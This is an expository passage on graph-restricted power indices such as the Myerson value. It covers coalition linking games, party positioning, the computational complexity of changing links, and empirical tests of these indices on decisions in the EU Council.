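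In the opening example, a player alone produces nothing, any two produce 60, and all three produce 72. The table compares this game with the voting game [51; 40, 20, 40], in which the players have 40, 20 and 40 votes and a coalition needs 51 to win.

| Links | Payoffs of A, B and C in the opening example | Values in [51; 40, 20, 40] |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 30, 30, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A–B and B–C | 14, 44, 14 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
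| all three | 24, 24, 24 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Suppose that A and B have formed the first link. If B also linked with C, B would receive 44 and the other two 14 each. But A and C could then raise their payoffs to 24 each by linking with each other, which would reduce B's payoff to 24. B foresees this and declines to link with C, and A declines for the same reason. The game ends with one link and payoffs of 30, 30 and 0, although all three together could have produced 12 more. Aumann and Myerson point out that most solution concepts predict or assume that all three will cooperate.

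By the same reasoning, two parties in the voting game form a majority, share the power equally and keep the third out, even though every further link would at first benefit the party that accepted it. But if A and C refuse to govern as a pair, B can link to both and keep its value of 2/3, because no third link will follow. The line A–B–C is therefore a plausible final graph only if something other than bargaining over power keeps A and C apart.

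In this example, the parties that end up connected are also linked directly to one another. Aumann and Myerson asked whether this holds for every voting game. Feinberg's eight-party parliament, whose values appeared earlier, is a counterexample. Its graph connects all eight parties, but several pairs have no direct link, and no further link forms.

The linking game requires parties to foresee the consequences of a link several steps ahead. It also makes links permanent, so in a fully linked three-party parliament, A and B cannot both drop C, even though this would raise their values from 1/3 to 1/2. Real parties do break off cooperation, so the game's prediction is more convincing for formal agreements that are hard to leave than for a general willingness to talk.

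### Parties that choose their positions

A party can also change its links by changing its programme, which also affects its votes. Daiki Kishishita studies this in *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value*. Parties choose positions between 0 and 1, voters support the nearest party, and any two parties at most d apart have a link. Each party wants as high a Myerson value as possible, rather than as many votes as possible as in Anthony Downs's model of elections, which the title refers to.

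Kishishita looks only for equilibria that are symmetric around the median voter at 1/2. In an equilibrium, no party can gain by moving alone.

| Parties | Equilibrium positions | With d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | both at 1/2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | s, 1/2 and 1 − s, for any s from (1 − d)/2 to 1/2 | outer parties at most 0.2 apart |
| 4 | two at (1 − d)/2, two at (1 + d)/2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 |

With two parties, one that leaves the median gets fewer than half of the votes and has no power, so d does not matter.

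With three parties, the equilibria are the positions at which all three are linked to each other, including the outer two. Any two parties can then form a majority coalition, and each party has a value of 1/3. A party can't gain by moving, because the other two are still linked and have a majority without it. It can therefore be pivotal only when it joins second, which happens in a third of all orders. If the outer parties were more than d apart, either would have a value of at most 1/6 and could gain by moving to the centre. By contrast, three vote-maximising parties have no equilibrium in fixed positions.

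Four vote-maximising parties would stand in pairs at 1/4 and 3/4. Each pair would have exactly half the seats, and with d below 1/2 the pairs would not be linked. The calculations below, for d = 0.2, show why parties that care about the Myerson value would not stay there. In each, one of the two left-hand parties moves alone.

| Starting positions | Move | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
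| 0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 6/24 | 12/24 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.40 | 6/24 | 10/24 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.41 | 6/24 | 4/24 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.39 | 6/24 | 5/24 |

In the first row, a small step inward gives the left-hand pair 51 per cent of the seats, and its two parties share all the power. In the second row, the pairs are so close together that a party can move outward and win more votes while keeping all its links. When the pairs are exactly d apart, neither move helps, because a step inward loses votes without adding a link and a step outward breaks the party's links to the other pair.

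When d is smaller, parties find compromise harder and move towards the centre. Each wants to stay within reach of possible partners, so it has to stand closer to them. As d approaches zero, all positions in the three- and four-party equilibria approach the median.

In an extension, two extreme parties are fixed at 0 and 1, and two mainstream parties choose positions s and 1 − s. In equilibrium, the mainstream parties are close enough to link with each other but too far from the extremes to link with them, so s is greater than d and 1 − 2s is at most d. Together the mainstream parties have a majority, so each has a value of 1/2. The outcome resembles a cordon sanitaire, but without any agreement to exclude the extremes. The mainstream parties can stand farthest from the median when d is 1/3. They must be close to it when d is near 0, to keep their link with each other, and when d is near 1/2,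 to avoid links with the extremes. A smaller d therefore does not always pull them inward here.

The results depend on several assumptions:

- Policy has a single dimension, with voters spread evenly along it.
- Voters support the nearest party even if another choice would lead to a better government, and seats are proportional to votes.
- Parties choose their positions simultaneously and care only about their Myerson values.
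- One value of d applies to every pair of parties, and all parties know it.
- A chain of links works as well as a direct link.

The assumption about d seems the most fragile, because in the four-party equilibrium the two pairs stand exactly at the limit. A party slightly unsure of d would risk losing its links to two of its three potential partners there, so it would probably leave a margin by moving further towards the centre. The direction of the effect may therefore be more reliable than the exact positions. Kishishita leaves larger party systems open because several parties can then mediate at once. He also suggests limiting the length of the chains through which parties can cooperate.

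### Outsiders who change the links

Someone outside the parliament may also want to change the graph, perhaps a mediator who brings two parties together or a campaigner who turns them against each other. Joanna Kaczmarek and Jörg Rothe defined this as a computational problem in 2021. Given a weighted voting game, a graph, a party and a limit k, the problem is to decide whether adding at least one and at most k links can raise that party's power. Other versions cover lowering the power or keeping it the same, and deleting links instead of adding them. Researchers have studied all of these versions for both the Myerson value and the restricted Banzhaf index.

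The table for the four-party line shows that a new link can raise, lower or leave unchanged the value of a party outside that link. Adding B–D raises A's value and lowers C's, and adding A–C leaves B's and D's values unchanged.

*Control by Adding or Deleting Edges in Graph-Restricted Weighted Voting Games* (Kaczmarek, Rothe and Talmon, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds on how much adding or removing links can affect a party's power. For the Myerson value, one can bound the gain from a single new link by counting the orders in which parties can join. A link between i and j makes no difference until both have joined, so it can make i pivotal only in orders where i comes after j. These are half of all orders, so i gains at most 1/2. Two parties with no other links each gain 1/2 if they have a majority together but neither has one alone.

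For a third party, the link matters only in orders where that party comes after both i and j. These are a third of all orders, so the party's value rises or falls by at most 1/3. In [2; 1, 0, 1], the middle party's value falls by the full 1/3, to zero, when the outer parties form a link. Deleting a link has the same limits, but the two parties at its ends lose instead of gaining. Several links can have a larger effect, as in the three-party example, where B's value rises from zero with no links to 2/3 with two.

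Finding out whether a suitable change exists can be very hard. Even for a given set of links, a computer has to compare two power indices, and computing each one may require counting an enormous number of coalitions. The class PP covers comparisons between such counts, such as whether more groups of numbers add up to one total than to another. PP contains both NP and coNP, where coNP is the class of questions for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "no". A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class.

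Kaczmarek, Rothe and Talmon (2023), in *Complexity of Control by Adding or Deleting Edges*, report that raising and lowering a party's power are both PP-hard, whether one adds or deletes links, and that keeping its power the same is coNP-hard. The PP-hardness proofs need only a single added or deleted link. All these problems belong to NP^PP, the class of questions for which a computer could quickly check a proposed solution if it got immediate answers to PP questions.

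However, two of the printed proofs do not work, one for raising the restricted Banzhaf index by adding links and the other for deleting links. Their formulas imply that a party can lose power by gaining a link or gain power by losing one, which contradicts the results of Napel and colleagues. A small case of the second construction shows the error. In [15; 1, 1, 2, 3, 12, 1], suppose the last party is linked only to the first, and the others are all linked to one another. The formula gives the first party an index of 2/32 with or without its link to the last. That is correct without the link, but the index with the link is 3/32, because the formula misses the coalition of the parties with 12 and 2 votes and the last party.

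These problems may still be PP-hard, but the two proofs do not show it. The proof for lowering a party's power by adding links does not have this flaw, because it uses a link between two other parties. Chen, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2025), in *Control in Computational Social Choice*, summarise the later journal article more cautiously, saying that most of the problems are at least NP-hard or coNP-hard and some are PP-hard. The exact complexity remains open for links, but *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) shows that the corresponding problems for adding voters are NP^PP-complete.

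### What hardness does not prevent

These results concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every parliament unless some widely believed conjectures are false, but they give an actual parliament little protection against someone looking for the best change to its links. Ten parties form 45 pairs, so there are 15,225 ways to change one, two or three links. Each resulting graph has 1,024 coalitions, so a program has to check fewer than 16 million coalitions to find the best change.

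For larger bodies, the constructions often rely on vote counts with many digits, which parliamentary seat counts do not have. On trees, the pseudo-polynomial algorithms of Benati and colleagues can calculate the indices when the vote counts are small. On other graphs, an outsider can estimate each link's effect from random orders and choose the link that seems to help most. Chen and colleagues say that research on typical cases is still needed.

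Some changes take hardly any calculation to assess. Because the Myerson value passes the second test, giving a party more links never lowers its value, and removing links never raises it. An outsider who wants to weaken a party can therefore cut its links one by one, and once all are cut, the party has no power unless it has a majority alone. The difficult cases are those in which the outsider can make only a few changes or cannot change the party's own links.

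Analysts can influence a result in the same way by choosing which doubtful links to include. This is another reason to publish the values for every plausible graph.

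## Does the restriction make power indices more realistic?

The values depend so much on disputed links that a graph may not improve the measurement at all. Political scientists have argued about this mainly in the case of the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments vote on laws. By the mid-1990s, many researchers had used the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices to estimate each government's influence there.

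### Coalitions that never form

Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, objected that power indices ignore what governments want and therefore count coalitions that never form. In their example, seven governments with one vote each are placed on a line from government 1, which wants the least European integration, to government 7, which wants the most. A law needs five votes. There are 21 ways to choose five governments, but only 12345, 23456 and 34567 are connected on the line.

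The coalition 12346 cannot pass a law without government 5. If the existing law is to the left of government 1, any change that suits the other five also suits government 5, so it votes yes as well. The same holds if the existing law is to the right of government 6. If it is between 1 and 6, those two want to move it in opposite directions, so the coalition cannot agree on a change.

| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
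|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik index | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Share of places in the three connected coalitions | 2/30 | 4/30 | 6/30 | 6/30 | 6/30 | 4/30 | 2/30 |
| Myerson value | 1/30 | 2/30 | 8/30 | 8/30 | 8/30 | 2/30 | 1/30 |

Garrett and Tsebelis calculated the middle row. The Myerson value favours the centre even more, because governments 3, 4 and 5 have a veto in the restricted game.

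However, their reasoning rules out more than disconnected coalitions. If each government votes for the proposal or the existing law, whichever is closer to its own position, the yes votes all come from one side of the midpoint between them. The yes votes then always include government 1 or government 7, so a coalition of exactly governments 2 to 6 cannot form either. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, works through a similar seven-member committee. When governments vote only on policy, support builds up from one end of the line, so the fifth vote comes from government 5 or government 3. If both directions are equally likely, these two have power 1/2 each and the others have none. These are the values given by the rule with two end-to-end orders from the earlier comparison of indices, not by the Myerson value.

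The Myerson value suits bodies in which partners can keep others out of a coalition. Garrett and Tsebelis themselves point out that parties forming a government can do this by refusing another party cabinet posts, but that nobody in the Council can stop a government from voting yes.

Their second objection is about procedure. Suppose the seven governments are evenly spaced, the existing law is what government 1 wants, and the European Commission, which proposes laws, wants more integration than any of them. The Commission then proposes a law just short of what government 5 wants. Government 3, whose vote it needs, likes this slightly better than the existing law. The right to propose moves the result almost two places beyond government 3's position, but no list of winning coalitions includes that right, with or without a graph.

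Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, conclude that only non-cooperative game theory, which models each player's moves and preferences explicitly, can solve the problems. They add that earlier attempts to include preferences in power indices gave unstable and misleading results. A graph can cause similar instability. In the Greek case, two disputed links cut DIMAR's value by two thirds.

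### Judging a rule and predicting a bargain

Defenders of the classical indices reply that these indices are meant for judging voting rules before anyone knows the voters' preferences. Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, accept this purpose but distinguish it from prediction. Someone deciding which voting weights in the Council would be fair should ignore the countries' interests, which may change. A country that wants to estimate its influence over the next few years should use what it knows about the others' preferences. Even that information can soon be out of date, because an election may replace a social democratic minister with a right-wing one.

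Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, doubt that the indices are suitable even for designing institutions. They argue that treating all possible situations as equally likely makes the result depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The Banzhaf index treats every coalition of the other governments as equally likely, while the Shapley-Shubik index treats every coalition size as equally likely. If seven governments must all agree, each therefore has a power of 1/64 on the Banzhaf index and 1/7 on the Shapley-Shubik index. Not knowing the governments' preferences is not by itself a reason to choose either index. The objection matters less for comparing governments under the same voting rule, since both indices give all seven equal power.

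Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, go further than most defenders. They define power as the ability to affect outcomes, and say that it "resides in, and only in, a game form". A game form lists the players, their possible actions and the resulting outcomes, but not what the players want. On this definition, a player who could change the outcome has power even if it would never choose the action required.

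In one of Braham's examples, player a wins with either b or c, but b and c cannot win without a. If a makes one of them a take-it-or-leave-it offer, that player will accept almost nothing, because a could turn to the other instead. Napel and Widgrén had concluded that b and c have practically no power. Braham objects that each of them can still turn a winning coalition of two into a losing one by leaving it. The winning coalitions are the same as on the three-party line with a in the middle, so the dispute is about whether the outer parties deserve the 1/6 that the Myerson value gives each of them. The Myerson value counts their pivotal moves whether or not a sensible party would use them.

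The missing link is harder to reconcile with Braham and Holler's position. They object to measuring a player's power by using that player's own preferences. If A and C have no link because A dislikes C, A's Myerson value depends on A's preferences. If A's party statutes instead forbade a coalition with C, the restriction could count as part of the game form.

Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, deny that one can draw this line. They read Braham and Holler as saying that a person with claustrophobia doesn't have the option of taking the lift, but someone who always takes the stairs for exercise does, even though strong dislike shades into phobia. Their objection seems right for parties too. A refusal to govern with a rival may combine a conference resolution, a promise to voters and plain dislike, and the excluded coalition is equally unlikely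 whichever of these motivates the refusal.

Their own measure of power is how much the outcome would change if a player acted differently or wanted something different. Suppose three voters choose a point on a scale by majority vote, and the result is the middle voter's preferred position. If that position shifts slightly, the result shifts with it, but slight shifts by the others change nothing. The three therefore have powers of 0, 1 and 0. If nobody knows the positions yet and each voter is equally likely to be in the middle, each has an expected power of 1/3. The same measure thus gives the average tree solution when the order is known and the Shapley-Shubik index when it is unknown. The Myerson values of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 are between these two results.

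It seems best to leave the graph out when judging a constitution. On the four-party line, C has 14/24 of the power because of where the parties stand today, and that is no reason to change the voting rule. Using the graph to predict a bargain is justified if it improves the prediction, which can be tested.

### Power, success and luck

Influence is hard to observe, so tests usually look at whether players get what they want. The political theorist Brian Barry warned in 1980 that success may come from power or luck. A government whose wishes happen to match those of the powerful will often get what it wants even if nobody needs its vote.

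Napel and Widgrén illustrate the problem with a group of boys who vote on what to do in the afternoon, choosing from their leader's proposals. The leader's little brother may come along but has no vote. He often wants the same things as his brother, so on average he likes the group's decisions better than the voting boys do. The strategic power index, which Steunenberg and colleagues introduced in 1999, would rate him as more powerful than those boys because it measures how close outcomes are to a player's wishes on average. In *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) stress that this index combines preferences, decision rules and strategy. It is therefore richer than a count of coalitions, but it would still give the little brother a high score.

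### The test on the Council of the European Union

The main test of graph-restricted indices is by Benati and Vittucci Marzetti. Their data cover 331 disputed issues in 125 legislative proposals from 1996 to 2008. The researchers who compiled the data held 349 interviews with people who knew the negotiations. For each issue, they placed every government's preferred outcome and the final decision on a scale from 0 to 100. They also recorded how important the issue was to each government.

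Benati and Vittucci Marzetti calculated the indices for 119 issues under the rules for 15 member states, with a quota of 62 out of 87 votes, and for 46 issues under the Treaty of Nice's vote quota for 27 states. Each issue has its own line-clique graph, which links governments whose positions are the same or neighbouring. The analysis uses 2,988 of the 3,027 possible pairs of a state and an issue, presumably because some positions are missing.

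They compare four indices: the ordinary Banzhaf index, the ordinary Shapley-Shubik index, the Myerson value (which they call the graph-restricted Shapley index) and the connected-coalition Banzhaf index. The last counts how often a state turns a losing coalition into a connected winning one, then scales the counts to add up to 1. On the four-party line, C gets no credit for joining A and D because the resulting coalition is not connected. The counts for A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 4 and 2, so the index is 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. The Myerson values are 1/12, 1/12, 7/12 and 1/4.

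If an index measures influence, states with higher values should end up closer to the decision. The table shows how a state's distance from the decision changes when its index rises by one percentage point, with standard errors in brackets. The distances are on a roughly logarithmic scale, so −0.03 means about 3 per cent closer. Estimates marked "state" or "issue" allow for fixed differences between states or between issues.

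| Controls | Banzhaf | Connected-coalition Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik | Myerson value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.0043 (0.0122) | −0.0312 (0.0114) | −0.0038 (0.0111) | −0.0054 (0.0091) |
| importance | −0.0241 (0.0123) | −0.0468 (0.0114) | −0.0218 (0.0113) | −0.0157 (0.0091) |
| importance, state | 0.0107 (0.0408) | −0.0945 (0.0224) | 0.0037 (0.0438) | −0.0006 (0.0138) |
| importance, issue | −0.0050 (0.0099) | – | −0.0056 (0.0089) | – |
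| all three | – | −0.1272 (0.0186) | – | 0.0001 (0.0103) |

The connected-coalition Banzhaf index is significant at the 1 per cent level in every version. With all controls, a one-percentage-point increase in the index is associated with a distance about 12 per cent shorter. The two indices without a graph predict almost nothing, and each is significant at the 10 per cent level only once, when the only control is the importance of the issue.

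The Myerson value does no better than the unrestricted indices. It too is significant only at the 10 per cent level, in the same version, and its coefficient is practically zero with all controls. Only the Banzhaf variant supports the abstract's claim that graph-restricted indices can predict outcomes and unrestricted ones cannot.

### Why the two restricted indices differ

Benati and Vittucci Marzetti guess that the Banzhaf variant does better because its political assumptions are more realistic. This variant gives all connected coalitions equal probability and excludes those with a disconnected member. The Myerson value also includes orders of joining in which the coalition is disconnected at some point.

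This difference is smaller than it sounds. As the formula for computing the Myerson value showed, both indices can be calculated from the same list of connected majorities and the members each one needs. The Banzhaf variant counts each majority once, whereas the Myerson value weights them differently, from 1/12 to 1/4 on the four-party line. Disconnected coalitions affect only these weights, so the guess is in effect that equal weights describe the Council better.

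The weights can matter a lot. On the auctioning of carbon credits to airlines, the United Kingdom was towards the right-hand end of the scale. Its Banzhaf index falls from 0.078 without the graph to 0.010 with it, but its Shapley-Shubik index of 0.087 rises to a Myerson value of 0.131. Overall, the correlation between the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices is 0.997 without a graph and 0.879 with one.

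Benati and Vittucci Marzetti suggest, but did not try, swapping the two counting rules, so that the Banzhaf index would include disconnected coalitions and the Shapley-Shubik index would not. The swap would show whether the better prediction comes from leaving out disconnected coalitions or from ignoring the order of joining. The Banzhaf index that includes disconnected coalitions is the restricted Banzhaf index, scaled to add up to 1.

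### Influence or a central position

Even the successful index explains very little of the variation in distance. Without controls, the adjusted R² (the share of variation explained, corrected for the number of variables) is 0.0022. With all controls it is 0.5105, but almost all of this comes from differences between issues. The same model with the Myerson value, which contributes nothing, has an adjusted R² of 0.5023.

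Benati and Vittucci Marzetti say they cannot explain why the issue matters so much. Part of the reason may be that governments' distances from the decision depend on how positions are spread on each issue. Most distances are large if most governments are at 0 and the decision is at 100, and all are small if all positions are close together. We can therefore learn much about the typical distance from knowing the issue, but not who had influence.

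Luck is a more serious problem. If no government influenced the decision and it were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a government at 50 would be 25 points away from it on average, and one at 0 would be 50 points away. Since graph-restricted indices tend to favour central positions, they could predict success even if no government had any power. The controls do not remove this effect, because none of them measures how central a state is on a particular issue.

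It might also explain why the Banzhaf variant does better than the Myerson value. In the carbon credit case, the variant gives a state near the end of the scale far less power. One could check this by controlling for each state's distance from the middle of the other states' positions. If the index's coefficient then shrank towards zero, the index would mostly have been measuring how close a state is to the middle.

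The analysis also assumes that governments state their preferences sincerely. A government that wants 60 might ask for 100 to pull the compromise upwards. If the decision is 55, it gets almost what it wants, but its recorded position is 100, which is extreme and far from the outcome. Such exaggeration would make extreme positions look less successful than they are and strengthen the apparent link between central positions and success.

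Governments tend to be less successful on issues they consider more important. When the indices are calculated without the graph, a rating ten points higher on the importance scale goes with an outcome about 12 per cent further from the government's position. Benati and Vittucci Marzetti suggest that governments may call an issue important because they know their position is weak. Governments may also care most about issues on which they want something unusual, in which case neither importance nor weakness causes the other.

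### Averages over many issues

The choice of index matters less over a long period, because a state at the edge on one issue may be in the middle on the next. Benati and Vittucci Marzetti found that each state's unrestricted index is very close to the median of its restricted values across all issues.

The four-party example illustrates an extreme case of such averaging. Suppose the parties are arranged on a line, but each of the 24 possible orders is equally likely on any given issue.

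| Party | Shapley-Shubik index | Average Myerson value over all orders | Myerson value on the line A–B–C–D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The average is close to the Shapley-Shubik index, but B gains a little because in some orders it connects larger parties, and D loses a little because it is not always next to a partner with enough seats.

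For a body whose divisions change from issue to issue, the unrestricted index is therefore a reasonable estimate of average power, and it needs no data on positions. It is a poor estimate when the order stays fixed. In the three-party example, if B is in the middle on a share p of all issues and at an end on the rest, its average Myerson value is 1/6 + p/2. This gives 1/3 if B is in the middle a third of the time, 5/12 if half the time and 2/3 if always.

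Researchers disagree about whether governments' positions in the Council vary at random. Garrett and Tsebelis deny that they do, and point to Britain's long isolation and the conflict between the wealthy north and the poorer south. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) compared the Banzhaf index with three variants that use data on positions. The averages of the variants move towards the Banzhaf index, which suggests that no fixed order of states dominates. But the average differences for individual countries remain statistically significant, so a country can have a lasting advantage or disadvantage that the unrestricted Banzhaf index does not show.

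Badinger, Mühlböck and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Theoretical vs. empirical power indices*, using governments' votes in the Council between 1993 and 2011. They estimated the positions of the 27 states on a single scale and calculated indices using connected coalitions. The states' positions differ significantly, and as a result the indices with preferences often differ significantly from those without. When states vote in blocs, the gap between the two versions shrinks as the blocs grow for the Banzhaf index, but not for the Shapley-Shubik index. These results show that including preferences changes the measured distribution of power, but not that the new distribution predicts decisions better.

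Bilal and Hosli (1999), in *Connected Coalition Formation and Voting Power in the Council*, inferred likely coalitions from the structure of industry in the member states instead of from votes or interviews. Such data avoid the problem of insincere statements, but using them requires the extra assumption that governments side with one another when their industries have similar interests.

### Evidence from bargaining over shares

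The Myerson value is easiest to defend as a forecast of how parties will divide a prize, but the Council decides policy. A negative result for the Council therefore leaves open whether the value works for cabinet posts or a budget. Koki and Leonardos call the Greek parliament of 2012 a rare field experiment for power indices, but it provides only two rounds of government talks, and the allocation of ministries did not match the Myerson values.

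Laboratory experiments can come closer to a test, because the researcher sets the votes and the preferences and observes how the players divide the money. Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009) found that even small changes in players' preferences for particular partners led to statistically significant differences in their shares. The preferences also affected which coalitions formed. This supports using indices that include preferences to predict how players bargain, but it does not settle whether those preferences should enter as links, since a player may like one partner slightly more than another and still be willing to work with both. A direct test of the Myerson value would have to forbid some pairs from agreeing without a third player and compare the middle player's average share with 2/3.
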